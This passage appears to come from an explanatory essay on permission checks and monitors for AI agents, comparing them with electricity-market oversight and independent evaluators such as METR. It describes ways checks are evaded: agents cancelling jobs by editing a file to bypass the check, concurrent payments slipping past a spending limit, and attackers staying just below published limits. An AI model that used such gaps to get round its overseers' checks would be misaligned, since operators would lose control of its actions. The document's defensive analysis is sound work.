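The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. The agent hasn't broken it when it asks to pay. The confirmation may never come if the check allows the payment, but blocking the payment interferes with an agent that might have confirmed it a minute later. A company can get most of the benefit by requiring the agent to confirm each payment before making the next. A check can enforce this rule, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

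The theorem also explains why a check can't force a security agent to report a break-in. As with the unconfirmed payment, no single call breaks the rule.

Ray's result assumes that the check has the relevant facts. A check can add up payments exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgment. Ray applies a standard result from statistics to such cases. For each miss rate, the available information sets a minimum false alarm rate, and no combination of checks using the same information can go below it. New information can lower that minimum, as learning who owned job 4819 did.

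Ferrando sets out the conditions that even a check with perfect judgment must meet to prevent harm. Every effect has to pass through the check, and the action has to stop if the check refuses it or fails. Auto mode did not meet the first condition when agents cancelled jobs by editing a file. The check also has to handle actions one at a time. If an agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 limit and requests two $80 payments at the same moment, software that checks both against the $900 will approve both, and the total will reach $1,060.

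Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran a small model through 949 simulated tasks with and without a strict check. The check cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a matched comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those 5 to the agent acting differently after a block. A company therefore can't predict a check's effect just by applying it to recordings of past runs.

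### When harmful calls are rare

As an illustration, suppose an agent makes a million calls, of which 10 are harmful, and a check flags 80% of the harmful calls and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The check raises 8 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 626 is real. An employee who spent three minutes on each alarm would need about 250 hours to review them all.

Now suppose the company sends the flagged calls to an impact test that confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. About 7 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so one in 15 is real and the review takes a little over five hours. But the impact test also wrongly clears, on average, slightly less than one harmful call.

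This calculation assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. In practice, both stages may wrongly flag the same call for the same reason. For example, both could flag a legitimate database migration because such migrations are rare.

| Second stage | Harmful calls stopped, of 10 | Harmless calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5,000 |
| Errs independently | 7 | 100 |
| Repeats half of the first stage's false alarms | 7 | 2,500 |
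| Always agrees with the first stage | 8 | 5,000 |

None of these arrangements catches the two harmful calls that the first stage missed, because those calls never reach the second stage. The company could instead run both tests on every call and stop any call that either one flags. If the tests' errors were independent, this would miss an average of 0.2 harmful calls but stop about 25,000 harmless ones. If the impact test missed the same two calls as the first check, the company would get thousands of extra false alarms without catching any more harmful calls.

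Anthropic's two stages come close to the independent case, although both read the same text. The second stage confirms about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its true ones. This is possible because the first stage is designed to judge quickly, and a second reading clears many of its false alarms. But rereading the text can't reveal information that is missing from it.

Wu and colleagues tested that limit. A version of their check that read the whole conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the researchers had the same model predict the effects first, less harm got through, but the check still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When it received the observed effects instead, it blocked only 1%. A grid operator's impact test has the same advantage over its conduct test, because it adds a recalculated price rather than another judgment of the bid.

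False alarms also matter less if the agent can recover without help. At Anthropic's measured rates, the million calls would produce about 8 true alarms and 4,000 false ones, but the agent would only have to try again after most of the false ones. If a company has an employee review every alarm, its staff would have to review all of the roughly 4,000 false ones too.

### Outside scrutiny

An electricity seller can read the rules that may cut its bid, and the grid operator can't change them without FERC's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI can change their checks at any time, but both companies are fairly open about the rules. Claude Code users can print the default list of blocked actions and add to it, and OpenAI publishes Auto-review's source code.

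The larger difference is that New England's monitors report every year on how many bids the software cut, under which test, and what they think is wrong with the rules. Neither AI company's account is a regular count of this kind. Each describes a sample the company chose, and each appeared while the company was promoting the product. The academic tests are independent, but the researchers had only the access any customer can get, so they could show how a check handles a difficult request but not how often such requests arise in real work.

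Evaluators inside the companies could close that gap. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators in November.

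One of the first results of this access is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement resembles a market monitor's criticism of a grid operator.

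But readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The terms had been stricter for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing.

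Electricity markets publish their thresholds and total counts and keep only the reference levels of individual plants confidential. The same division could work for agent checks, because a yearly count of calls examined, calls blocked and errors found would reveal little about how a company trains its models. Publishing the exact limits is riskier, since an attacker could stay just below them. FERC rejected NYISO's request for secrecy in 2000, but JPMorgan later showed how much a seller can earn by studying the rules.

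Independent monitoring doesn't always lead to change. The New England operator still hasn't acted on its monitor's decade-old requests, but they are on the public record, so sellers, buyers and FERC can all ask why. METR's three reviews of Anthropic cover automated AI research and misalignment, which are much broader subjects than the error rate of a permission check. A comparable public record for auto mode would need someone with METR's access to repeat the measurements on real work every year.
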